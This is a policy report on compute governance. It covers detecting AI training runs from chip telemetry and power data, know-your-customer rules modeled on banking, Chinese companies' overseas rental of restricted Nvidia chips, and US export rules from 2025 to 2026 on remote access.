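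Even with better measurement, a provider cannot tell how much of a customer's computing went into one model. Egan and Heim note that developers experiment and refine as they go, so their total use may be two to four times that of the training run. In the example, the final run could have taken as little as 2.6 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the total on the bill. A provider can therefore be fairly sure that a customer with a small bill has not crossed a high threshold, but a large bill does not show that a customer has crossed it, and the provider would have to ask what the chips were used for.

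### Telling training from serving a finished model

Chips do different work when they train a model than when they run a finished one. A finished model processes text in a single forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each of the model's numbers, and then an update that makes the adjustments. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text.

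Large training runs also use power in a regular pattern. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step, and their power use drops during each pause. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power use of large clusters may fall by 80 to 95 percent within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Chips that serve a finished model don't have this shared pattern, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and take different amounts of work.

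This rhythm can show up on the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the utility Dominion recorded a data-center load that rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a grid stability problem.

Earlier research on recognizing workloads had a narrower aim. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers records of processor and memory use from thousands of jobs on a computing cluster, each labeled with one of ten neural-network models. Heim and colleagues report that programs trained on these records classified AI workloads among the ten models with 95 percent accuracy, but warn that commercial providers might not do as well. In most studies of this kind, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on only a few kinds of hardware, whereas a provider's customers use all sorts of software. An error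 rate of 5 percent might also be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether they could tell if a chip was training a model or doing something else. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a data-center chip newer than the H100. Training accounted for 867 jobs and inference for 352. The other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulations. The researchers took nine readings from each chip every second, including its power use, temperature and memory use. Nvidia's chips supply these readings without slowing down, and the readings contain none of the customer's code or data.

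A program that examined the readings in 30-second stretches classified 98.2 percent of them correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training and misclassified 3.06 percent of the other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the examples used to build the program, it still classified more than 99 percent of the work on that chip correctly.

A provider that checks continuously would get many false alarms, even at a rate of about 3 percent. A customer who rents a chip for 30 days and never trains anything produces 86,400 half-minute stretches, and the program would flag about 2,600 of them. The provider could deal with this by looking at the proportion of stretches flagged, which should be almost all of them for a customer who is training and about 3 percent for an average customer who is not. However, some harmless work may resemble training so closely that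 the program flags it constantly. Watching those customers for longer would not help, and the provider would have to ask them what they were doing.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider first list the hardware arrangements it offers that are powerful enough to train an advanced model, which may be only a few. It would then collect examples of different workloads on each arrangement and use them to build a classifier. Customers who rent this hardware would declare what they intend to do with it, the provider would check their declarations with the classifier, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. The provider would also have to update the classifier as new chips and training methods change the workload patterns.

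Rahman and Tajdari ran jobs on eight chips at most, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Those larger runs may be easier for a provider to recognize. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to recognize than training on one, because the traffic between the chips gives additional evidence.

A provider can trust readings from machines it controls, but an outside inspector who suspects the provider cannot, because whoever controls the software could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on software by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a chip closely related to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work, at 10 million measurements per second. Their program separated training, inference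 and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. The update at the end of each training step was the easiest feature to recognize. An inspector using this method would need physical access to the hardware, probably all the time.

A power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the regular fluctuations of a training run. Their program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of the periods when no large run was under way. Two readings a second were enough. When they combined the results over each day, the program raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

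These figures are less certain than the others because all the power data were simulated, and the researchers built the inference part of the simulation themselves. In the simulation, one workload also takes 90 percent of the power used for AI, which resembles a campus leased to a single developer more than a building shared by hundreds of customers.

Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the meter detects a regular rhythm, whatever its cause. A finished model processing a large batch of documents may produce a similar rhythm, and so may faulty equipment. They found that power management on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, made the chip's power draw swing every two to three seconds, about the same pace as the load that Dominion recorded. They expect such swings to fade in a large cluster, where the chips would not be synchronized.

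All these results are for customers who do not try to hide their work. A disguised training run is harder to detect, although most of the disguises researchers have tried waste computing power.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training material instead of learning only from text that already exists. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, divide each step into three stages. The model first writes answers to a set of problems, usually several per problem. A program or another model then scores the answers, for example by running the code they contain. Finally, the chips adjust the model so that answers like the successful ones become more likely. The first stage is inference, the same kind of work that chips do when they serve a finished model. It has to be repeated throughout the run because, as *Rollout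 Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model changes with every update and the old answers soon go out of date.

Writing the answers can take up most of the training time. He et al., of ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured this on models with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). With answers limited to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), writing took 84 percent of the time when the model was learning to program and 91 percent when it was learning mathematics. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the figure exceeded 95 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a lower figure, 70 percent of computing resources, at a limit of 16,000 tokens.

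The length of the answers probably explains much of the variation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models trained with reinforcement learning in two stages. Writing answers took 37 and 23 percent of the time in the first stage, and 81 and 87 percent in the second, when the models reasoned at greater length. Answers may also grow longer within a single run. In one described by He and colleagues, the average rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. A provider that checked such a run at the beginning and again a few weeks later might find that the share of time spent writing answers had changed considerably.

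This undermines the test results, because none of them shows how well a classifier handles reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training jobs, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three other kinds of training. Some developers also divide the stages of reinforcement learning between separate groups of chips. A classifier that classified each chip separately could then correctly label most of the cluster as doing inference, and the provider might wrongly conclude that the customer was serving a finished model.

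Converting chip-hours to operations also becomes less reliable. While a model writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour than in ordinary training. Chips also sit idle while the longest answers finish. He and colleagues found that leading systems left more than 46 percent of their chips' capacity unused. A provider that assumed 40 percent utilization would probably overestimate the operations in such a run.

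Network traffic might still help a provider distinguish reinforcement learning from serving a model to customers. In reinforcement learning, each update to the model has to be sent to the chips that generate answers, and most of the answers stay inside the cluster. A company that serves customers sends the answers out to them and updates its model far less often. These differences seem promising, but the tests described here did not examine them.

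Even with a perfect classifier, regulators who limit the operations used to train a model would have to decide whether to count the computation spent on writing practice answers. Counting it could make the total several times larger. In the CantoneseLLM project, the second stage of reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours, while the ordinary training and tuning took 327. The project started from existing models, so the proportion would be different for a model trained from scratch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, partly because models now become more capable when they use more computation to answer.

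### The banking model

Egan and Heim modeled their design on banking rules that are decades old. American banks have to identify their customers and the owners behind them, and assess each customer's risk. They look more closely at riskier customers, sometimes by commissioning an intelligence report on a company or its owners. They then monitor the accounts and report anything suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury that writes rules for banks, investigates violations and analyzes the reports.

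Banks also have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. A threshold in total operations would work similarly, because the business compares a number it already has with a limit and doesn't need to judge the customer's motives. Suspicious-activity reports do require judgment, which is easier for banks than for cloud providers because banks can see who paid whom and how much. A cloud provider can see how much a customer computes, but not the contents of the work.

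According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the banking rules' reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and the number of reports rose sharply. Egan and Heim concluded that a scheme for cloud providers would need substantial penalties from the start. Regulators would also need to recognize violations, which could be difficult if providers understood the technology much better than regulators did.

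Banks bear most of the cost of know-your-customer rules in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN, the agency that receives their reports, including money for 350 staff. The institutions' spending was nearly 180 times that budget. A staff of that size can hardly study every report the banks file.

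A scheme for large training runs could avoid this imbalance, because few companies can afford such runs and few providers can supply the chips. Officials could read every report and question the companies concerned. With so few customers, thorough identity checks would be affordable, and the customers should already have the documents because their banks will have asked for them. But if the threshold were low enough to include many universities and small firms, the scheme would start to resemble the one for banks.

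In banking, FinCEN has had trouble with shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide the people who control them. Egan and Heim warned that cloud customers might use them too. They thought officials might have to make their own inquiries, which would be feasible while there were few customers.

The banking system also has to work across borders, because money can move to the country with the weakest rules. In 1989 the Group of Seven large industrial democracies founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set common standards. It now has 40 recommendations, including customer checks, which its members put into their own laws. It also lists countries with seriously deficient safeguards, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Members tell their banks to take extra care with customers from those countries, and may impose further restrictions. A separate organization,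 the Egmont Group, connects the financial intelligence agencies of 166 jurisdictions so they can share what they learn.

Countries have a strong reason to comply because, as Heim and colleagues note, full access to the American banking system depends on meeting the FATF's standards. They propose a similar body for computing power, as do Egan and Heim. It would align the rules for providers and pass on warnings about risky customers. The United States and its allies could refuse to export advanced chips to countries that did not take part. This threat would work only while the United States and its allies led the world in making such chips, and it could harm their own chip industry.

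States also agree more readily about money laundering than about AI. Most governments want to stop terrorists and organized criminals from moving money, but a government that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated might offer lax rules to attract data centers, much as Ireland has attracted multinational companies with low taxes. China and the United States each want to lead in AI, and either might use a customer-reporting scheme to learn about the other's companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that, at least among close allies, providers could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with Washington.

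## Chinese companies that rented restricted chips abroad

While Americans debated customer checks, large Chinese technology companies were renting Nvidia's best chips in other Asian countries. The best-documented customers are ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and journalists' anonymous sources, so many details remain uncertain.

Such rentals were generally legal because of the "cloud loophole", which was still open in July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). But under rules introduced in 2023, exporters needed a license to ship the chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips stayed in a third country such as Malaysia. So it matters whether each provider was really an independent business.

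### ByteDance in Malaysia

On March 12, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow Chinese companies to import. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would own and operate the chips, in 500 racks of 72, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani would buy the racks from Aivres, a server maker in California, for more than $2.5 billion.

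Reuters, summarizing the report, wrote that ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from its customers. The Decoder adds that ByteDance was also negotiating for capacity in Indonesia. Each B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the Malaysian cluster would match roughly 90,000 H100s. At 50 percent utilization, it could perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about 13 days. But ByteDance could also use the cluster for small experiments and for running finished models.

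Nvidia considers the arrangement legal, provided Aolani builds the cluster in compliance with export controls, and Aolani says it follows the rules. The Journal's sources were describing a plan, but a spokesman said Aolani was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, according to The Standard's *China’s ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. That is about 4 percent of the planned purchase. An export official would want to know who was paying for the rest, because a customer that finances an entire cluster may look like its real buyer.

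### Tencent in Japan and Australia

Datasection is a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. It owns B200 chips in a data center near Osaka and rents out their computing power, according to Benzinga (2025). Datasection announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney, but described the customer only as "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers". Barron's identified the customer as Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, Barron's source had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan.

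The Financial Times also named Tencent in December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter. Its report, as quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, says Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with Tencent for a significant portion of the 15,000 chips. Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party. The newspaper called the strategy legal.

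Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm who the customer was. "I don't say yes; I don't say no," he told Barron's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China’s Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. Nvidia defended selling chips to such clouds, saying that the export rules allow them by design. It is unclear what Tencent used the chips for.

### Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed

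The evidence about Alibaba is more detailed because Reuters obtained internal records from its provider, the Singapore company Megaspeed. The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That total exaggerates the size of the business. It includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

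Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both belong to an agreement running until March 2028. Other entries concern projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered much of its hardware from Aivres, the same company that was to supply the racks for ByteDance. The numbers of chips below assume eight in each server and 72 in each Blackwell module, which are the usual numbers:

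| Order from Aivres | Price | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 Blackwell modules | $804 million | 17,900 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |

Two of these orders match entries for Alibaba. One agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, which is also the number of H200 servers in the third row. Another adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), or exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules. That is the speed of a 72-chip rack on 16-bit numbers. Speedmatrix therefore probably bought both batches to serve Alibaba, though the matching numbers do not prove it.

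Alibaba's two large deposits may also have covered nearly the full price of the machines it was renting. They come to about $3.45 million per system, while Speedmatrix paid $3.2 million for each GB300 module, or about $3.8 million including additional components. This comparison assumes the systems were similar.

Other records support this. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes a June 2024 agreement in which Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, had alleged in May that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The deposits make this more plausible, but a customer that pays billions in advance for a service would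 want security in any case.

The records do not show who used the computing power or what they used it for, and they do not show any hardware reaching China. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

### Who controlled Megaspeed, and where its chips went

Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its launch, according to the Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its revenue rose from zero in 2023 to $294 million in 2024, and its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion.

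It is hard to tell from public filings who controls Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and that the same two Singaporean citizens are the only listed officers of both. Media reports indicated that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, stepped down as managing director in late 2023, but American officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August.

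In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

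The main question is whether all of Megaspeed's chips stayed in its data centers. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked those data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The missing chips might have been in storage, in another building or in China. In November 2026 Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. This suggests that restricted chips reached China, but it does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied them.

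On November 23 Commerce put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that a diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and promised to challenge it, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department’s Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that there were still no public charges on December 1.

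### What a customer check would have shown

The Journal reported that Aolani and ByteDance were planning the cluster together and that Aolani could legally rent it to ByteDance. Aolani would therefore have learned nothing new from a know-your-customer check on ByteDance. The check would have mattered only if Aolani had told a government that did not already know ByteDance was the customer.

Megaspeed could also have identified Alibaba easily. Apex has its registered office in a building that Alibaba leases, and its immediate owner is a Cayman Islands company in the Alibaba group. A company accepting a $2 billion deposit would presumably check its customer's address and owner. However, the form the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 might not have named Alibaba, because it called for beneficial owners who are individuals. The proposed training report would have been more useful, since it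 would have included the customer's ultimate owners.

If the third party signed the contract with Datasection, a check limited to the direct customer would have produced only the third party's name, not Tencent's. But Datasection knew enough about the final user to describe it in a public announcement. A rule requiring providers to name the final user, as far as they knew it, would probably have revealed Tencent.

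The doubts about Megaspeed concern the provider itself, so checks on its customers would not have resolved them. Its suppliers would have had to examine Megaspeed before selling it the chips. The company register would have shown them Swiftdata and two Singaporean officers, but no obvious Chinese owner. Megaspeed's spending was more suspicious, because it had no revenue in 2023 but was ordering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers soon afterward. Egan and Heim had suggested treating money of unclear origin as a warning sign, and a supplier that asked for the source might have learned of Apex's deposits. The supplier would then have had to decide whether Alibaba was an ordinary customer paying in advance or the real buyer.

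One of those suppliers, Aivres, has ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

A check on Megaspeed's owners, however thorough, would not have shown where its chips were. Smugglers who take chips to China do not need a cloud account, so no provider would have a customer to report. To detect smuggling, inspectors would have to count the chips and compare the total with import records. Nvidia's visits reportedly exposed a discrepancy of that kind.

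None of these checks would have shown whether ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba trained a large model. The providers might have been able to tell, but only if they had looked for signs of training in the chips' activity or network traffic.

### Would Washington have received a report?

The 2024 proposal would not have required reports on any of these rentals, because it covered only American cloud providers and the foreign companies that resell their services. Aolani is a Southeast Asian company, Datasection is Japanese and Megaspeed is Singaporean. They rented out their own chips, so they did not need an account with an American provider. Nvidia and Aivres are based in the United States, but they sold hardware, which the proposal did not cover.

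ByteDance's contract with Aolani would probably have been large enough to report if Aolani had been an American company. At peak 8-bit speed, 36,000 B200s perform about 1.8 × 10^20 operations per second, well above the speed threshold in the interim definition from Biden's AI order. They could also pass the order's threshold for total operations within weeks.

The countries where the providers operate could have required reports instead. But Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it would have had little reason to collect customers' names for the US government. It does cooperate when its own laws may be involved, and its officers joined the inspection of Megaspeed. Its police have been investigating the company over suspected breaches of Singaporean law. Malaysia, where Megaspeed has its main data centers, said it was monitoring compliance with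 its regulations, according to Thairath Online.

The US government learned about Megaspeed by monitoring chip shipments and requesting Nvidia's records. It had more influence over the suppliers than over the Asian companies that rented out the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, uses that influence to restrict the supply of chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies.

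## Export rules of 2025 and 2026 that turn on who uses the data center

BIS has little power to make a Malaysian company report its customers, but it can decide whether that company gets more Nvidia chips. It used this power increasingly between January 2025 and November 2026. Customer checks, which had stalled as a cybersecurity measure, returned as conditions for obtaining chips. But BIS's policy was inconsistent. It published one sweeping rule and then declined to enforce it, and it made some advanced chips easier for Chinese companies to buy ten months before it restricted what they could rent.

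### The Diffusion Rule and two sets of guidance

The most ambitious of these measures was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, buyers in the top tier needed no license, applicants in the middle tier could expect approval, and those in the bottom tier, which included China, could expect refusal.

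BIS also wanted to limit what Chinese companies could rent in other countries. Data center operators could seek a standing authorization to import chips in bulk, but it came with conditions on who could use the chips remotely.

The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A foreign company that trained such a model on an American cloud might therefore have needed a license to transfer the weights to its own country. The cloud provider would have had to consider the size of the training run, much as under the 2024 proposal.

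Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply fully. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance on foreign cloud providers that train AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. A supplier that knew a provider planned such training might need a license to sell it chips if the model would help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered providers that already had the chips and Americans who assisted them. But the guidance did not require a supplier to apply for a license on learning that a Chinese company wanted to train an ordinary chatbot in Malaysia.

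A year later BIS had to clarify whether exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that this requirement had applied since November 17, 2023, and that the Diffusion Rule then added a worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could argue that the older one had lapsed too.

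In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rejected this reading. The older requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so exporters still had to apply. BIS also said that genuine data center operators did not have to halt ongoing activities if they otherwise followed the rules.

The guidance concerned only companies that receive chips, so it did not affect rentals from independent providers such as ByteDance's in Malaysia.

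### Selling H200s to China

By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also changed its policy on shipments to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, covers Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones. Officials now judge each application to ship these chips to China or Macau on its merits, instead of presuming they will refuse it.

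The Federal Register text lists the conditions an applicant must meet, several of which protect American buyers. For example, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships for use in the United States. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could ship at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

Another condition is a know-your-customer requirement. The company that ultimately receives the chips must have "rigorous" procedures for screening remote users, who use the chips over the internet, and for keeping out unauthorized ones, such as parties that American export rules prohibit from receiving the chips. The license application must also list remote users in countries that the rule names.

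Here a Chinese cloud company may be the one checking customers, and the customers it has to turn away may also be Chinese. American officials would find it hard to confirm that it had turned them away, especially if the Chinese government wanted them served. The list of remote users is easier to examine, but it describes the applicant's plans, and a cloud company's customers change every week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also doubts that the new H200 policy is practical to enforce, and adds that the sales give China more high-end chips to develop better models.

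The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' purchases in third countries. On paper, Alibaba had a better chance of getting a license to import H200s to Hangzhou than to install them in its own data center in Malaysia. It could still rent them in Malaysia without a license. The Institute for Security and Technology called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips.

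### A license for data centers with Chinese customers

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication on November 19, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then amend it. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology, but the chips are the same.

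The main provision requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center serving companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies only if the data center gives these companies "significant" computing power, defined as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Officials decide each application on its merits.

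This is an end-use control, which makes a license depend on what will happen to the goods after delivery. BIS has told cloud providers since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and it has not withdrawn that position. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule narrows the old exemption without abolishing it. A Malaysian provider still exports nothing when a customer in Beijing logs in, but its chips are subject to American export rules, and how those rules apply now depends partly on who the customer is.

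The rules apply to the chips even after they leave the United States, and to many that never enter it. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, using American technology, which brings the chips under American rules. Foreign-made products with only a small share of American content are often exempt. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this exemption does not apply here, so a company cannot avoid the license requirement by building the chips into a server abroad.

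### What 12,000,000 TPP means

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to pass the threshold of 12 million. It takes the same number of H200s, which have more memory but calculate at the same speed. About 300 B200s would reach the threshold, or a little over four of the 72-chip racks in ByteDance's planned cluster.

Renting 760 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs about $36,500 a day, which many medium-sized companies could afford. The rentals that made news were far larger. For example, ByteDance's cluster of 36,000 B200s would be about 120 times the threshold.

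The threshold is low compared with the computing power used to train the largest models. At 50 percent utilization, 760 H100s would take 21 years to repeat the computation used to train Grok 4. But they could match the estimated training computation of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months, so a customer just under the threshold could still exceed the lowest of the proposed training caps.

TPP does not depend on how long the chips are rented, so a company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend appears to be over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years is under it.

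It is less clear whose chips count toward the total. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. Suppose a data center in Osaka has ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each. No customer comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and how chips are added up in their comments to BIS.

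An operator also has to add up computing power across "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance work between them and copy data to one another so that they function as a unit. A customer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by using two connected sites, which Biden's AI order might have allowed. But Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and a careful operator might keep those customers at an unconnected site below the threshold.

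A Chinese company could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers. It might then have 7,000 chips without any provider crossing the threshold or knowing about the other nine. This would be useful for experiments and for running finished models, but less useful for training one large model. If the customer connected the sites to train one, BIS might consider them linked, but somebody would first have to notice the connection.

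### Knowing who the customer is

"Knowledge" again includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the license requirement by not asking obvious questions. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This is a know-your-customer duty, though BIS's summary of it is much less specific than the 2024 proposal, which lists addresses, payment details and logins.

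The rule is better than the 2024 proposal for identifying subsidiaries of large Chinese companies, because it is based on the ultimate parent instead of individual owners. Megaspeed's customer Apex, for example, would count as Chinese because it belongs to Alibaba.

Companies with mixed ownership are harder to classify. If a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a Thai developer, due diligence should reveal the investment, but the developer's headquarters and ultimate parent may still be in Thailand. The supplier has to judge who really controls the company. A Chinese business that moves its headquarters to Singapore raises a similar problem.

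The new rule also covers "indirect" access. Tencent reportedly rented chips from the Japanese company Datasection through a third party. If Datasection knew that Tencent was the user, the third party's nationality alone would not determine whether the rule applied.

Suppliers usually know less than data center operators. In a hypothetical case, a server maker in California sells 1,000 H200s to a company in Osaka that plans to rent them to Japanese banks. The server maker checks the plan and ships the chips without a license. A year later the banks leave, and the Osaka company offers all 1,000 chips to a Chinese company. The server maker didn't break the rule, because only what it knew at the time of the sale counts. But the Osaka company now needs a license.

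American export rules treat a change in the use or user of chips within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chips have not moved. The law firm Morrison Foerster adds that the duty to comply applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that had no part in the original export. An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers for as long as it uses the hardware.

### Recommendation systems

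BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. It considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to Chinese technology companies, since ByteDance's TikTok depends on recommendations and Alibaba runs large online stores.

The exemption also makes the type of computation relevant, unlike the rest of the provision. The same chips can train a recommendation system or a language model, so a provider that relies on the exemption needs some reason to believe that the customer is doing the permitted work. It could ask the customer for a declaration and compare that with the chips' activity, as Heim and colleagues proposed for training. But telling whether chips are training a recommendation system or a language model may be harder than telling whether they are training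 a model at all. Companies that combine the two kinds of model would create further borderline cases.

### Data centers that already have Chinese customers

A license requirement for new chips would do little about chips that Chinese companies were already renting, so BIS also set a deadline for existing data centers. Those that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies and want to continue must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

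That phrase is vague, but the threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year or two to stay competitive, and less serious for one that plans to keep its current hardware until it wears out. BIS can also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which would make it hard for them to buy other American goods.

Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used data centers remotely. Nvidia and others had described such arrangements as legal. If BIS takes a stricter view of some of them, operators may hesitate to apply, because applying would reveal to the government what they have been doing.

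### Five more countries

The rule separately requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that companies there will divert chips. The secretary of commerce can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the exempt companies must file monthly, while Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file. These are sometimes the same company, for example when an American cloud provider ships servers to its own site in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security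 has published reporting instructions but warns that they may change.

The exemption applies only to the license requirement for these five countries. An American company that rents more than about 760 H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia would still need a license because ByteDance is the customer.

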